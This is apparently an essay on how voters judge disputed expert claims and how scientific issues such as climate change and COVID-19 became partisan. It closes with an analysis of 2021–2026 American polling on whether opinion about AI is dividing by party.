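The philosopher Elizabeth Anderson wanted criteria that ordinary citizens could apply by searching the web. In *Democracy, Public Policy, and Lay Assessments of Scientific Testimony* (2011), she ranked people by expertise, from laypeople, through scientists trained in other fields, to active researchers who are recognised leaders in the field. She then proposed checking whether the experts are honest and responsible. Conflicts of interest, faked results and quotations taken out of context count against their honesty. Irresponsible experts avoid peer review, promote crackpot theories, or repeat refuted claims without answering the refutations. Anderson advised citizens to look for a consensus among the experts they have found to be trustworthy.

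Anderson applied these criteria to climate change, where they give a clear answer because the trustworthy experts overwhelmingly agree. On AI, they would help a voter dismiss a commentator with no training who invents quotations, or a chief executive who has never done research, but they don't help her choose between Hinton and LeCun. Both rank at the top if the relevant field is neural networks, but their ranking is much less clear if it is AI safety, since neither is known mainly for work in that field. Nobody has shown that either man faked results, and both argue their case openly against other experts. LeCun's business interests count against him here too, but when the voter then looks for a consensus, she finds estimates from 0 to 100 per cent.

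### Who looks like an expert?

People may not apply such tests fairly, even when the tests give a clear answer. In *Cultural Cognition of Scientific Consensus* (2011), Dan Kahan, Hank Jenkins-Smith and Donald Braman showed Americans descriptions of invented scientists with doctorates and posts at leading universities. Each scientist had supposedly written a book about climate change, nuclear waste or carrying concealed handguns. The researchers varied whether an extract from the book described the risk as high or low, and asked whether the author was a knowledgeable and trustworthy expert.

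When the scientist described climate change as an established danger, people with individualistic values were over 70 percentage points less likely than people with egalitarian values to see him as an expert. When he had the same credentials but said the evidence was unsettled, egalitarians were over 50 points less likely than individualists to see him as one. People also tended to believe that most scientists agreed with their own side.

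This isn't necessarily pure prejudice, because someone who is nearly certain that a claim is false has some reason to doubt a stranger who makes it, just as she would doubt a mathematician who got a simple sum wrong. But if she accepts as experts only those who already agree with her, she can't learn from experts that she is mistaken. Some people in Lupia and McCubbins's prison experiment may have judged the talk show hosts this way.

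A voter who already dislikes technology companies might therefore find Hinton the more impressive scientist, while one who dislikes regulation might prefer LeCun. Each could cite the scientist's prizes and publications, despite having chosen him for his conclusion. Kahan's experiment did not cover AI. Many people have weaker opinions about AI than about guns or climate change, so the effect might be smaller for now.

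### Messages about AI

*How Scientific Consensus Messaging Promotes Public Support for Socially Good AI* (2026), published in *Science Communication*, reports two preregistered experiments that applied the gateway belief model to AI. Messages about scientific consensus raised people's estimates of how much scientists agree. Higher estimates were associated with more favourable beliefs and more hope, which were in turn associated with more support for AI research and more willingness to raise awareness of it. The beliefs mattered more among people who doubted that scientists could work together effectively, while hope mattered more among those who trusted them to.

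The effects on support were indirect, so Kahan's objection to the 2015 climate study may apply here too. People who already liked AI research may have been more willing to believe that scientists agree about it. The experiments also concerned AI for socially good purposes, which is much easier to agree on than superintelligence. They are evidence that consensus messages about AI can work where a consensus exists, but they don't show how a voter should decide when scientists disagree.

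*Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability* (Brodeur, Cook and Valenta, 2025) tested whether it matters who delivers the message. Most of the 2,142 American participants read a short text about AI and the environment from either a scientist or a journalist. Some texts described AI's benefits, such as more efficient buildings, and others its drawbacks, such as the electricity needed to train AI models. A control group read nothing.

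Participants then rated AI's effect on the environment from −100 (negative) to 100 (positive). The control group averaged 8.5. The favourable text raised ratings by about 20 points whether a scientist or a journalist delivered it. The unfavourable text lowered them by 28 points when it came from a scientist and by 30 from a journalist. The unfavourable text also raised support for environmental regulation of AI companies by about 5 points, on a scale of the same length, and made people more pessimistic about AI's effect on humanity in general. The source made a significant difference to only one outcome, how much people wanted an AI-enabled fridge.

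So people who happened to read different texts ended up about 50 points apart on the same question. Each text was incomplete, and in ordinary life a reader may also see only one side. But the experiment does not show that people ignore expertise, because the journalist was reporting scientists' findings in both versions. A fairer test would attribute the same claim to a scientist and to someone with no scientific support, then have a second scientist contradict it.

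### What can a layperson infer from the disagreement itself?

If experts who pass Anderson's checks still disagree, a layperson can't dismiss either side as cranks. She also can't say that scientists have shown the risk to be either low or high. But someone who wants to go ahead with a dangerous project usually has to show that it is safe, and a regulator wouldn't approve a drug just because one of two respected chemists thought it harmless.

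*But experts don't all agree about the risks!* treats the disagreement as a sign that the field is immature. It argues that immaturity makes a disaster less likely in most fields, because physicists who still disagreed about the nature of matter could not have built an atomic bomb. AI is different because companies can train more and more capable systems without understanding how they work inside. That is a good reason not to be reassured by the disagreement. But experts might be just as divided if the danger were imaginary, since nobody can yet prove whether it is real. If disagreement is equally likely either way, it should not change a voter's estimate of the risk. The paper also advises readers to assess both sides' arguments for themselves, but they looked for an expert because they needed help with that task.

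Whether the dispute leaves a voter stuck depends on her values. Suppose she can't decide between Hinton's figure, taken as 50 per cent, and LeCun's zero. If w is the chance she gives to Hinton being right, her own estimate of the risk is

50% × w.

The woman in the earlier example would support a ban on superintelligence if the chance of catastrophe were above 1 per cent. She would therefore support it if she thought Hinton had more than a 2 per cent chance of being right. To oppose it, she would have to be at least 98 per cent sure that LeCun is right, and nothing in Goldman's or Anderson's tests could justify that confidence. Her neighbour, whose threshold was 20 per cent, would support the ban only if he gave Hinton more than a 40 per cent chance of being right. He has to choose between the experts, and the tests give him little help.

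A weakness of the woman's reasoning is that it gives the most alarming forecaster the most influence. Field reports that the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy puts the chance of catastrophe at 99 per cent. If she gave him just over a 1 per cent chance of being right and everyone else's estimate were zero, she would still support the ban. If she applied the same rule to every technology that somebody respectable has called deadly, she would ban a great many of them. She also has to consider disagreement about the benefits. If some credible experts think superintelligence would cure most diseases, she can't treat that benefit as zero just because others doubt it, and the larger she thinks it might be, the more risk she should be willing to accept.

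## How did earlier scientific questions become partisan?

Climate scientists agree far more than AI researchers do, but American voters divided over climate change anyway. Before the Kyoto Protocol, a 1997 treaty to cut greenhouse gas emissions, Republicans and Democrats had similar beliefs about the climate. By 2000, Gallup found Democrats 14 percentage points more likely than Republicans to worry a great deal about it, and by 2017, 49 points more likely. The political scientists Eric Merkley and Dominik Stecula cite these figures in the Breakthrough Institute's *How Liberal Elites Have Cued Climate Polarization* and point out that the scientific consensus became clearer over the same years.

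The best-known explanation is organised denial. In *Merchants of Doubt* (2010), the historians Naomi Oreskes and Erik Conway describe how industry groups, conservative think tanks and a few contrarian scientists spread doubt about the science, helped by journalists who presented both sides. *Climate change denial skepticism*, a literature review, traces denial to the energy industry and conservative organisations of the mid-twentieth century. Merkley and Stecula accept that such a campaign existed and may have influenced Republican politicians, but doubt that many voters heard it.

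### Who appeared in the climate news

A study of American climate news from 1984 to 2014, including coverage in The Wall Street Journal and on Fox News, found that people and groups who denied the science appeared in at most a quarter of articles. Only 8 per cent of articles gave the case against the science equal weight or favoured it. The share of coverage that stressed scientific uncertainty fell from nearly 45 per cent during the Kyoto debate to about 10 per cent in 2014, while the share that featured politicians rose from about a quarter around the time of Kyoto to more than half in 2014.

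Most of those politicians were Democrats. At times, Democratic leaders appeared in more than half of climate stories, and at least 90 per cent of their messages endorsed the science or action to cut emissions. Republicans appeared less and less after 2001, eventually in fewer than 10 per cent of stories, and their messages were mixed. Under George W. Bush, fewer than 20 per cent of those messages cast doubt on the science. In Barack Obama's second term, more than 40 per cent opposed either the science or action.

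Suppose someone reads 100 climate stories, 50 of them with a message from a Democrat and 10 with one from a Republican. If 90 per cent of the Democratic messages favour action and 40 per cent of the Republican ones oppose it, she reads 45 Democratic messages for action and 4 Republican messages against it. Al Gore, the former Democratic vice president, featured in more than half of Fox News stories about climate change in 2007, the year after his film *An Inconvenient Truth* came out. About 75 per cent of Republicans had an unfavourable opinion of him.

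These counts may understate the other side's success. Climate Social Science Network's *Anti-climate action statements get more visibility in news coverage, study finds* (2020) reports that a researcher named Wetts ran 1,768 press releases through plagiarism-detection software to see which newspapers had used, and found that statements against climate action got more visibility. Both findings could be true, since a side that says little may still get much of it printed. Opposing a carbon tax is also different from denying that the planet is warming, and Merkley and Stecula complain that earlier researchers often confused the two. Brookings' *The growing divide in media coverage of climate change* warns against judging the news by a few leading newspapers, because different parts of American society get their news from different places.

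### Did Democrats put Republicans off?

Zaller's model predicts that attentive Republicans will reject a message from Democrats. Merkley and Stecula (2020) think such messages can also push Republicans toward the opposite view. In *Party Cues in the News*, they combined nearly 200 opinion polls into a quarterly measure of climate scepticism from 2001 to 2014, and used software to track party messages in the news. Scepticism rose and fell with cues from party leaders, especially Democrats, and the Democratic cues tended to come before the Republican scepticism.

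That order is only weak evidence of cause, because something else, such as a climate bill, could prompt Democrats to speak and Republicans to object. So the researchers also ran an experiment with 3,000 Americans recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. Republicans who learned that Democratic politicians endorsed climate science gave more sceptical answers. Democratic cues can therefore cause a backlash, but an experiment with a single cue can't show how much such cues contributed to a 49-point gap over two decades.

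A Republican who knows that Gore likes regulation can reasonably infer that she would dislike his remedies. But his support is not evidence of whether the planet is warming, and if it makes her doubt a true claim, by the accuracy standard she would have been better off not hearing him. Troy Campbell and Aaron Kay's *Solution Aversion* (2014) suggests why people confuse whether a problem is real with whether they like the proposed remedy. In their experiments, Republicans were more willing to accept climate science when the proposed remedy relied on the free market than when it relied on regulation.

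Brulle, Carmichael and Jenkins (2012), in *Shifting public opinion on climate change*, studied why the country as a whole became more or less concerned about climate change between 2002 and 2010. They found that cues from political leaders and the state of the economy had the largest effects. Media coverage mattered too, but it largely followed the leaders and the economy. Extreme weather had no effect, and publicity for scientific findings had very little.

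Two of the three researchers later extended the analysis to 74 surveys through the end of 2013, and scored statements from Congress as for or against climate science and action. Political leaders, campaign groups and the economy influenced public concern, and so did the weather, which had not in the earlier analysis. Scientific information again had no influence. The researchers had only 52 data points and thought their fullest model probably fitted them too closely, so neither result about the weather is very secure. Politicians may also talk about the climate more when voters already care about it.

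The econometrician Jan Magnus concludes instead that social pressure shapes American opinion on climate change much more than the media do. If so, many people may get their party's position from friends and neighbours. He also estimates that concern about the climate in Democratic counties would rise slightly if Republicans controlled all the news, a result similar to Merkley and Stecula's backlash.

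### COVID-19, from tweets to polls

The parties took decades to move apart on climate change, but only weeks on COVID-19. In *Elusive consensus*, Green, Edgerton and colleagues (2020) analysed tweets about the pandemic that members of Congress sent between mid-January and the end of March 2020. They tested how often a computer could identify the author's party from a tweet's text and date alone, and treated a higher success rate as a sign that the parties were further apart.

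Guesses about which party sent a tweet about COVID-19 were right 76 per cent of the time, according to *The Partisan Impact on Local Government Dissemination of COVID-19 Information*. But always guessing "Democrat" would have been right almost two times in three, because Scientific American reports that Democrats sent nearly twice as many of the tweets as Republicans. Democrats wrote more about public health, testing and workers, and Republicans wrote more about China, business and opening the economy, so the two parties were not necessarily contradicting each other.

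Democrats and Republicans differed little over COVID-19 at first. Ohio State News' *Twitter posts reveal polarization in Congress on COVID-19* reports that polarization in Congress members' Twitter posts peaked in the week beginning 9 February 2020, fell slightly in early to mid-March, and grew again later that month as the parties debated economic relief. By early May, 92 per cent of Democrats and 35 per cent of Republicans opposed reopening the economy immediately, according to a poll cited in *Political Identity Over Personal Impact*. In another poll that month, 97 per cent of Democrats and 39 per cent of Republicans were significantly worried about the virus.

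The politicians split along party lines before voters did, but that doesn't prove voters followed them. The virus hit New York and other mostly Democratic cities early, so Democrats may have had more reason to worry.

Alexandra Flores and colleagues provide much better evidence of cause in *Politicians Polarize and Experts Depolarize Public Support for COVID-19 Management Policies Across Countries* (2022). They ran survey experiments in which 12,955 people in Brazil, Israel, Italy, South Korea, Sweden, the United Kingdom and the United States judged pandemic policies, and they varied who had supposedly proposed each policy. Both liberals and conservatives supported the same policy more when it came from their own side's politicians than from the other side's. Policies from non-partisan experts or from a coalition of both sides won wider support. Participants trusted experts about as readily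 as their own side's politicians and distrusted the other side's politicians.

Americans were not unusually polarized in these experiments, yet the United States divided over the pandemic more than Canada did. *A Rare Moment of Cross-Partisan Consensus* (Merkley, Bridgman and colleagues, 2020) describes agreement in Canada among both the parties and the public. Flores and her colleagues did not study Canada, but their results suggest that Canadians might have divided too if their leaders had.

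In those experiments, experts proposed a policy and no other experts contradicted them. Real experts can divide along political lines. Levin, Bukowski and colleagues (2023), in *The political polarization of COVID-19 treatments among physicians and laypeople*, found that political ideology predicted beliefs about COVID-19 treatments among both American critical care doctors and laypeople. A preference for partisan cable news helped explain the division, while exposure to scientific research did not. A patient who asked her doctor about a treatment might therefore have received a party cue without knowing it.

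### How much of the sequence is proven?

Both cases suggest a similar order of events. First, a new question comes up, and few people have firm opinions about it. Party leaders then take different sides, or at least talk about different parts of the problem. Journalists build their coverage around the politicians, and the party supporters who follow that coverage most closely divide first.

Researchers have shown in experiments that a leader's position can change what supporters and opponents think. They have much weaker evidence about why leaders take sides, because nobody can randomly assign parties to agree or disagree. The evidence on news coverage is also limited mostly to timing. Politicians made up a larger share of climate coverage as the public divided, but journalists may have quoted them more because the division was already newsworthy.

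The evidence that attentive people divide first comes mainly from comparisons between surveys. In *A Cooling Climate for Change*, Guber (2013) compared Gallup polls from 1990, 2000 and 2010 and found that people seemed to sort themselves by party on environmental questions only as they gained information and became familiar with their leaders' cues. As with Zaller's evidence, the attentive may have been more partisan to begin with.

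Tesler (2017), in *Elite Domination of Public Doubts About Climate Change (Not Evolution)*, found that the amount of political news conservatives took in was perhaps the strongest predictor of their doubts about climate change but had no influence on their doubts about evolution. This partly answers the objection that following the news is only a sign of being very conservative, since in that case it should have predicted both. Tesler's comparisons across periods and countries, along with an experiment, also pointed to the influence of political rhetoric.

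It is harder to establish whether such divisions change what people do. *Polarization and health-related behaviors and outcomes during the COVID-19 pandemic*, a systematic review, included only nine studies, all cross-sectional, meaning they compared people or places at one time. Even if such studies find that polarized places fared worse, they can't easily show that polarization was the reason.

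### Why didn't genetically modified food divide the parties?

In a 2016 Pew Research Center survey, 39 per cent of Republicans and 40 per cent of Democrats said that genetically modified food was worse for people's health than other food. Poor or "balanced" reporting isn't enough to explain why the parties divided over climate change but not over this issue, because the reporting on genetically modified food was worse. In *Are Experts (News)Worthy?* (2020), Merkley found that about 30 per cent of relevant coverage of genetically modified food carried messages from experts who agreed with the scientific consensus, compared with almost 60 per cent for climate change. When an expert appeared, a contrarian expert disputed the point in roughly 40 per cent of articles, compared with 17 per cent for climate change.

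Politicians and campaigners argued about genetically modified food, but the argument did not divide Republicans from Democrats. Members of both parties voted for the labelling law that Congress passed in 2016. The remedies were also smaller than those for climate change. Cutting emissions means changing how a country produces energy, which raises old disagreements about taxes and regulation. Modified crops were already in the food supply, but a worried shopper could buy something else without waiting for a law.

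A single comparison can't show which of these differences mattered most or whether the calm will last. Merkley and Stecula also gave vaccines as an example of an issue with broad support in both parties. According to Gallup, the share of Republicans who thought it extremely important for parents to vaccinate their children then fell from 52 per cent in 2019 to 26 per cent in 2024, while the share of Democrats barely changed.

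An issue can also stay non-partisan without the public being well informed. In surveys Pew published in 2015, 88 per cent of scientists but only 37 per cent of the public said genetically modified food was safe to eat. By the accuracy standard, much of the public did badly even though the parties had not divided over the issue. But people could change their minds about the food without disagreeing with their party.

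### Can a warning protect people from manufactured doubt?

In *Counteracting the Politicization of Science*, Bolsen and Druckman (2015) tested whether scientists could defend a finding against people who want to cast doubt on it. They define politicization as emphasising the uncertainty in all science to make people doubt that scientists agree. Someone can do this without saying anything false or belonging to a political party.

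The researchers expected a warning beforehand to work better than a correction afterwards, because first impressions affect how people judge later information. In an earlier study, they had shown people a favourable or unfavourable message about a new technology, such as genetically modified food, and given everyone the same further information about ten days later. People thought the evidence that matched their first message was stronger, and they even took neutral facts as support for it.

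The new experiments involved 2,484 Americans. Half answered questions about fracking, which extracts oil and gas by fracturing rock with pressurised fluid, and half about carbon nanotubes, tiny graphite tubes that can turn sunlight into electricity. One group for each technology read nothing. Another read about a favourable study in a leading scientific journal. The remaining groups also read a passage about how politics nearly always colours scientific work and makes it unclear what to believe. The passage mentioned possible pollution but cited no study.

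Some of these people first read a warning that scientists agreed about the technology's benefits and that nobody should politicize the question. Others read almost the same words afterwards, as a correction. The researchers also told one correction group at the start to be even-handed and to expect to justify their opinions. The table shows the share of each group that supported the technology.

| What people read | Support for fracking | Support for carbon nanotubes |
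|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 17% | 22% |
| Favourable science | 95% | 94% |
| Favourable science, then doubt | 4% | 17% |
| Warning, then science and doubt | 95% | 95% |
| Science and doubt, then correction | 20% | 32% |
| Science and doubt, then correction, with a request to be even-handed | 85% | 76% |

The passage about politics more than cancelled the effect of the science, and the warning restored it completely. A correction alone raised support only slightly above the level among people who had read nothing, and for fracking the difference could have been due to chance. The request to be even-handed made the correction much more effective. Bolsen and Druckman did not test the request without a correction, so its effect alone is unclear.

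Effects this large are unlikely outside a survey. Most participants knew nothing about either technology and gave their opinions soon after reading a few sentences about it. The researchers describe the results as a possible upper limit. But the doubts came from unnamed people, and a voter who hears them from her party's leader has an extra reason to believe them.

The warning stated that a consensus of scientists thought nanotubes were better for the environment than other ways of producing energy. Participants believed this, though the researchers told them afterwards that it was debatable. A company could use the same wording to protect a false claim of consensus from honest critics.

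### Signs that a question is becoming partisan

The first sign that an issue is becoming partisan will probably be in what politicians say. If a reader could guess a speaker's party from an unsigned statement about the issue, the parties' cues have begun to diverge. In 2020, a reader could have done this with statements from members of Congress by mid-February. Votes and bill sponsorship take longer to reveal a split, but they are harder to dismiss as a difference in style.

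In news coverage, the relevant measures are how often politicians appear compared with scientists and which party the politicians belong to. The climate case suggests that heavy coverage of one party can be a bad sign even when its leaders are entirely right about the science.

The overall gap between the parties in a poll can stay small until late in the process. Pollsters can learn more by comparing the gap among people who follow politics closely with the gap among people who don't, since the attentive are likely to divide first. They should ask about facts as well as policies. Supporters of rival parties can disagree about a policy because they want different things, but that doesn't explain disagreement about the result of a published experiment. If that disagreement grows as the evidence improves, many of the supporters are probably relying on their parties.

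Researchers can test whether a politician's endorsement makes people doubt a scientific finding by telling one group that scientists endorsed it, another that a Democrat did, and a third that a Republican did. If people doubt the finding only when a politician from the other party endorses it, that party's leaders can no longer help scientists persuade them by repeating it.

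## Is opinion on AI dividing by party?

In 2021, Republicans worried more than Democrats about AI in daily life, but by 2026 Democrats worried more. Pew Research Center (2026) has asked Americans every year whether the growing use of AI makes them feel more concerned than excited, more excited than concerned, or both equally. The table gives the percentage who were more concerned than excited, with independents counted under the party they lean towards.

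| Year | Republicans | Democrats | Which party was more concerned |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 45 | 31 | Republicans, by 14 points |
| 2022 | 45 | 31 | Republicans, by 14 points |
| 2023 | 59 | 46 | Republicans, by 13 points |
| 2024 | 55 | 46 | Republicans, by 9 points |
| 2025 | 50 | 51 | Democrats, by 1 point |
| 2026 | 49 | 56 | Democrats, by 7 points |

The parties have swapped places on concern about AI, but the gap between them in 2026 was half the size of the gap in 2021. In *Republicans, Democrats now equally concerned about AI in daily life*, Anderson and Bishop (2025) described the two parties' shares as nearly identical. The gap has widened only since then, and one year of widening is weak evidence of a trend toward partisan polarization.

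The national share of people concerned about AI was 52 per cent in both 2023 and 2026, because concern rose by 10 points among Democrats and fell by 10 among Republicans.

The parties swapped places on other questions too. In 2024, 70 per cent of Republicans and 58 per cent of Democrats told Pew that AI would lead to fewer jobs over the next 20 years. In 2026, 68 per cent of Republicans and 75 per cent of Democrats said so. Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* (2026) reports that between late 2024 and August 2026, Democrats' confidence in AI to act in the public interest fell from 56 to 44 per cent, while Republicans' rose from 45 to 56.

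### Did attentive partisans divide first?

Since 2023, concern has risen from 45 to 63 per cent among liberal Democrats and fallen by 14 points among conservative Republicans, and these two groups account for most of the change. Pew found no significant change among moderate and conservative Democrats, or among moderate and liberal Republicans.

This is roughly what Zaller's model predicts, if committed liberals and conservatives follow political news more closely than moderates do. But Pew grouped people by ideology, not by how closely they follow political news. Its liberal Democrats include people who read about politics every day and people who rarely do but have always distrusted big business. If concern rose only among the daily readers, they probably picked it up from the news, but an equal rise in both groups would be evidence against the model. Without that comparison, Pew's figures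 fit the prediction but hardly test it.

### How far apart are the parties now?

In April 2025, Eichen, Theodoridis and colleagues (2025) of the University of Massachusetts Amherst found that 66 per cent of Democrats and 54 per cent of Republicans wanted the government to regulate AI strictly. They had expected a partisan divide but concluded that the parties agreed. Once they controlled for ideology, race, education, gender, income and age, party made no significant difference to support for strict regulation.

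That conclusion is a little too strong. A 12-point gap is small by American standards, but it isn't zero. Ideology is also a large part of what separates the parties, so controlling for it removes some of the divide the researchers were looking for. If liberals and conservatives are moving apart, as they seem to be in Pew's figures, this method could miss much of the movement.

By 2026, the size of the gap between the parties depended heavily on the question. In a survey of 1,330 citizens that the Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026) ran in February and March, 45 per cent of Democrats and 38 per cent of Republicans expected AI to be bad for the United States over the next decade, a gap of 7 points. ScienceBlog's *Most Americans Think AI Will Make Their Lives Worse* reports that in the same survey, the parties were 24 points apart on whether the government had done too little to regulate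 AI.

The table compares that result with later ones. In late May, YouGov (2026) asked about the pace of AI, and YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) covers a September poll about AI's risks. Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* reports a poll by the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC. The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *AJC poll* (2026) covers an October poll of likely voters in Georgia, and The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* reports a national poll from the same month for ABC News and The Washington Post.

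| Reported by | What people said | Democrats | Republicans | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ScienceBlog, February–March | The government has done too little to regulate AI | 77% | 53% | 24 |
| YouGov, May–June | AI is advancing too quickly | 71% | 66% | 5 |
| YouGov, September | The risks of AI are very serious | 53% | 29% | 24 |
| Los Angeles Times, September | AI is developing too fast | about 75% | about 50% | about 25 |
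| The Atlanta Journal-Constitution, October | The government should do more to regulate AI | 82% | 61% | 21 |
| The Pulse of NH, October | AI is bad for society | 63% | 47% | 16 |
| The Pulse of NH, October | AI brings a high risk of human extinction | 40% | 24% | 16 |

The two questions about speed are nearly the same, yet the gap between the parties was 5 points in one poll and about 25 in the other a few months later. Republicans may have stopped thinking that AI was moving too fast after Trump rejected calls to slow it down, which would be a striking case of following a leader. But different pollsters asked the questions, and pollsters often get different answers even in the same week. One of them would have to ask the same question again to show whether opinion had changed.

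Majorities in both parties favour more regulation, but the 24-point gap between them (77 and 53 per cent) is larger than ScienceBlog suggests when it describes the gap as shrinking to "almost nothing". Most people in both parties also told the AP-NORC poll that it was very or extremely important for the government to keep AI under human control, as did about 8 in 10 adults overall.

The question about extinction is the most relevant to superintelligence. It is a question of fact, so different values alone don't explain the 16-point gap between the parties' supporters. Experts disagree about it too, so nobody can say which party's supporters are more accurate.

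### What party leaders were saying

For several years, politicians had no party line on AI. In *How New Issues Become Polarized*, Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff (2026) surveyed 129 state legislators in late 2021 and early 2022 and studied how AI laws passed in Idaho, Colorado and Illinois. Legislators from both parties often worked together, partly because neither party was identified with the issue and both would listen to non-partisan experts. Only about 2 per cent of the legislators contacted took part in the survey, so the three case studies are probably better evidence. Cooperation became harder once AI was tied to subjects the parties already fought over, lobbyists became better organised, and legislators moved from mild measures to stricter rules.

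In May 2025, the House of Representatives passed Trump's tax and spending bill, which contained a ten-year ban on state AI laws. Marsha Blackburn, a Republican senator from Tennessee, and 17 Republican governors opposed the ban. In July, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it. A voter who followed the news that summer would have found it hard to tell which party favored regulating AI.

In December, the White House tried again to stop states from regulating AI. Trump signed an order telling his administration to sue states that did and to withhold money from them. Schneier on Security's *As the US Midterms Approach, AI Is Going to Emerge* (2026) argues that this clarified where America's political factions stood on AI. The order did clarify Trump's position, but around the same time the Democratic leader in the House avoided taking a position on a ban because the question had not yet reached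 the leadership, according to Demand Progress' *As Democratic Leader Jeffries Keeps Quiet*.

Republicans continued to disagree with one another about AI regulation in 2026. POLITICO's *Poll* (2026) reports that the White House opposed a Utah Republican legislator's AI safety bill, and that Florida's Republican governor, Ron DeSantis, tried and failed to pass an AI "bill of rights". Many Democrats in Congress preferred to wait until after the November elections to pass anything. But Cervantes (2026), in *How do Democrats, Republicans feel about AI*, reports that in June Bernie Sanders proposed giving the public half of the largest AI companies and attacked "Big Tech oligarchs".

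In September, AI executives asked for a slowdown. Trump refused because he thought it would give China an advantage. He also called warnings about AI a "hoax". At the end of the month, he and six companies agreed to a voluntary accord under which the companies would police themselves. By November, many Democratic candidates were campaigning against data centres, and many Republican candidates had distanced themselves from Trump's support for building them.

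For most of this period, voters could get a clear cue from Trump, a mixed one from other Republicans, and little from the Democratic leadership.

### Where Republicans did not follow Trump

The ban on state AI laws is the best-known case. The Institute for Family Studies' *Americans Oppose the AI Regulation Moratorium by a 3-to-1 Margin* (2025) is the source of the usually quoted 3-to-1 figure, which covers all voters: 55 per cent opposed the ban and 18 per cent supported it. Among Trump voters, 44 per cent opposed it and 23 per cent supported it, a little less than 2 to 1, and a third were unsure.

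Those figures date from June 2025. In the Institute for Family Studies' *Poll*, taken that autumn when the White House was backing a second attempt at the ban, 43 per cent of Trump voters were against it and 25 per cent were in favour, so their views had hardly changed. The institute opposes the ban and claims majorities against it in both parties, but 43 per cent is not a majority. The later question was about adding the ban to a military spending bill, and some people may have disliked that whatever they thought of the ban itself.

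Trump voters may have known what he wanted and disagreed, or they may not have known. A clause in a spending bill is easy to miss, whereas *Follow the Leader?* and the Danish surveys covered subjects that had been in the news for weeks or months.

*Trump and AI* (2026), a poll of 1,007 likely voters in mid-September 2026, supports the second reading. Only 42 per cent of Republicans thought Trump cared more about innovation in AI than about safety, while 28 per cent thought he cared more about safety and 30 per cent weren't sure. Democrats had a clearer idea of his priorities, since 63 per cent said innovation. When asked about their own priorities, 73 per cent of Republicans chose safety. Some of them may have assumed that Trump agreed with them, just as people in *Heuristic Projection* assumed that unfamiliar interest groups did. Although 77 per cent of Republicans approved of the job Trump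 was doing as president, only 40 per cent approved of his AI policy. Just 18 per cent disapproved, and the rest had no opinion.

People who identify with Trump's Make America Great Again (MAGA) movement do seem closer to his position. In the POLITICO poll, they split evenly, 42 to 42 per cent, between making AI safe and developing it as fast as possible to beat China. Among his other voters, 54 per cent put safety first, even if it meant that China developed AI faster. This resembles Barber and Pope's finding that people who approved of Trump were among the most likely to follow him. Still, even MAGA supporters were no more likely to choose beating China, which is Trump's position, than to choose safety. Only 13 per cent of all Trump voters wanted the federal government to stay out of regulating AI altogether.

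Change Research's *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* (2026) likewise reports that more Republicans wanted AI regulation than opposed it, even when the question mentioned losing ground to China. But Republicans who want AI regulated could still be following party cues, such as those from Blackburn or DeSantis.

### Which party do voters trust on AI?

Polls disagree about which party voters prefer on AI. In April 2026, Fox News (2026) found that 51 per cent of voters thought Democrats would handle AI better and 46 per cent thought Republicans would, a difference within the margin of error. On 15 September, *Voters give edge to GOP over Dems on AI* (Rothschild, 2026) reported a small Republican lead in a New York Times/Siena poll that was otherwise bad for the party. A week later, Rasmussen Reports' *Artificial Intelligence Issue Favors Democrats* reported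 a significant Democratic advantage. At the end of the month, Quinnipiac University Poll's *Generic Ballot For Control Of U.S. House* (2026) found that independents were siding with Democrats on AI.

Many voters probably have no settled view and will name a party if a pollster asks them to. That is more likely than voters having changed their minds twice in September. When AP-NORC let people say that they trusted neither party on AI, about 4 in 10 did. Only about half of each party's own supporters said their party was better equipped to deal with it. In March, The Washington Times (2026) reported an NBC News poll in which 33 per cent of voters thought both parties were inadequate on AI and another 24 per cent saw little difference between them.

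Americans are more likely to see little difference between the candidates on AI than on immigration, an older issue. In the Annenberg survey, 24 per cent said that Trump and Kamala Harris, his opponent in 2024, would have done about the same job on AI, while only 7 per cent said so about immigration. By the reasoning in *The Democratic Dilemma*, someone who doubts that her party knows anything about AI, or that it is on her side, has little reason to be persuaded by its advice.

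### Why might the parties have swapped places?

Republicans became less worried about AI as Trump became the leading advocate of developing it faster, but his influence may not explain the change. Their concern had already fallen by 4 points in 2024, when Joe Biden was still president. It fell by another 5 points by June 2025, but by only 1 after that, while Trump's position was becoming clearer.

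The timing also fits poorly with the idea that Democratic voters followed their leaders. Their concern rose by 5 points between 2024 and June 2025, months before their leader in the House avoided taking a position on the ban on state laws. If they were responding to a politician, it was probably Trump, much as Republicans became more sceptical about climate science when they heard Democrats endorse it. Harris voters already opposed the ban by 65 to 14 per cent in June 2025. It is at least as likely that Democratic politicians noticed their voters' views and then moved towards them.

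People may worry less about a powerful new technology when their own party runs the government that is supposed to control it. In all six Pew surveys, the party out of the White House was at least as worried as the party in it. In March 2025, two months after Trump returned to office, Anderson and Bishop found that 54 per cent of Republicans but only 36 per cent of Democrats trusted the United States to regulate AI effectively, while 54 per cent of Democrats trusted the European Union to do so. If this explanation is right, the parties should swap places again when a Democrat becomes president, even if no politician mentions AI. So far, there has been only one change of president to judge by.

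In August 2026, according to The Conversation's *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms* (2026), 76 per cent of Democrats and 52 per cent of Republicans opposed building data centres in their communities. Voters later approved 40 of 41 measures restricting them. This opposition grew through 2026, so it is a poor explanation for changes Pew had recorded by June 2025. It could have contributed to the rise in Democrats' concern since then, but noise and electricity bills affect moderates as much as anyone, and moderates' views barely changed.

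Concern about the environment may explain the party divide better than the bills do. It was the most common reason that people in the August survey gave for opposing data centres, mentioned by 28 per cent, while 13 per cent expressed distrust of AI or the industry. Democrats already cared more about environmental harm, so data centres may have drawn AI into an existing argument between the parties. The ABC/Post poll offers some support for this. Majorities in both parties saw a high risk that AI would hack secure computer systems, a danger neither party is known for worrying about. But 66 per cent of Democrats and only 36 per cent of Republicans saw a high risk that AI would increase economic inequality, which the parties were arguing about long before AI. That 30-point gap is almost twice the gap on extinction.

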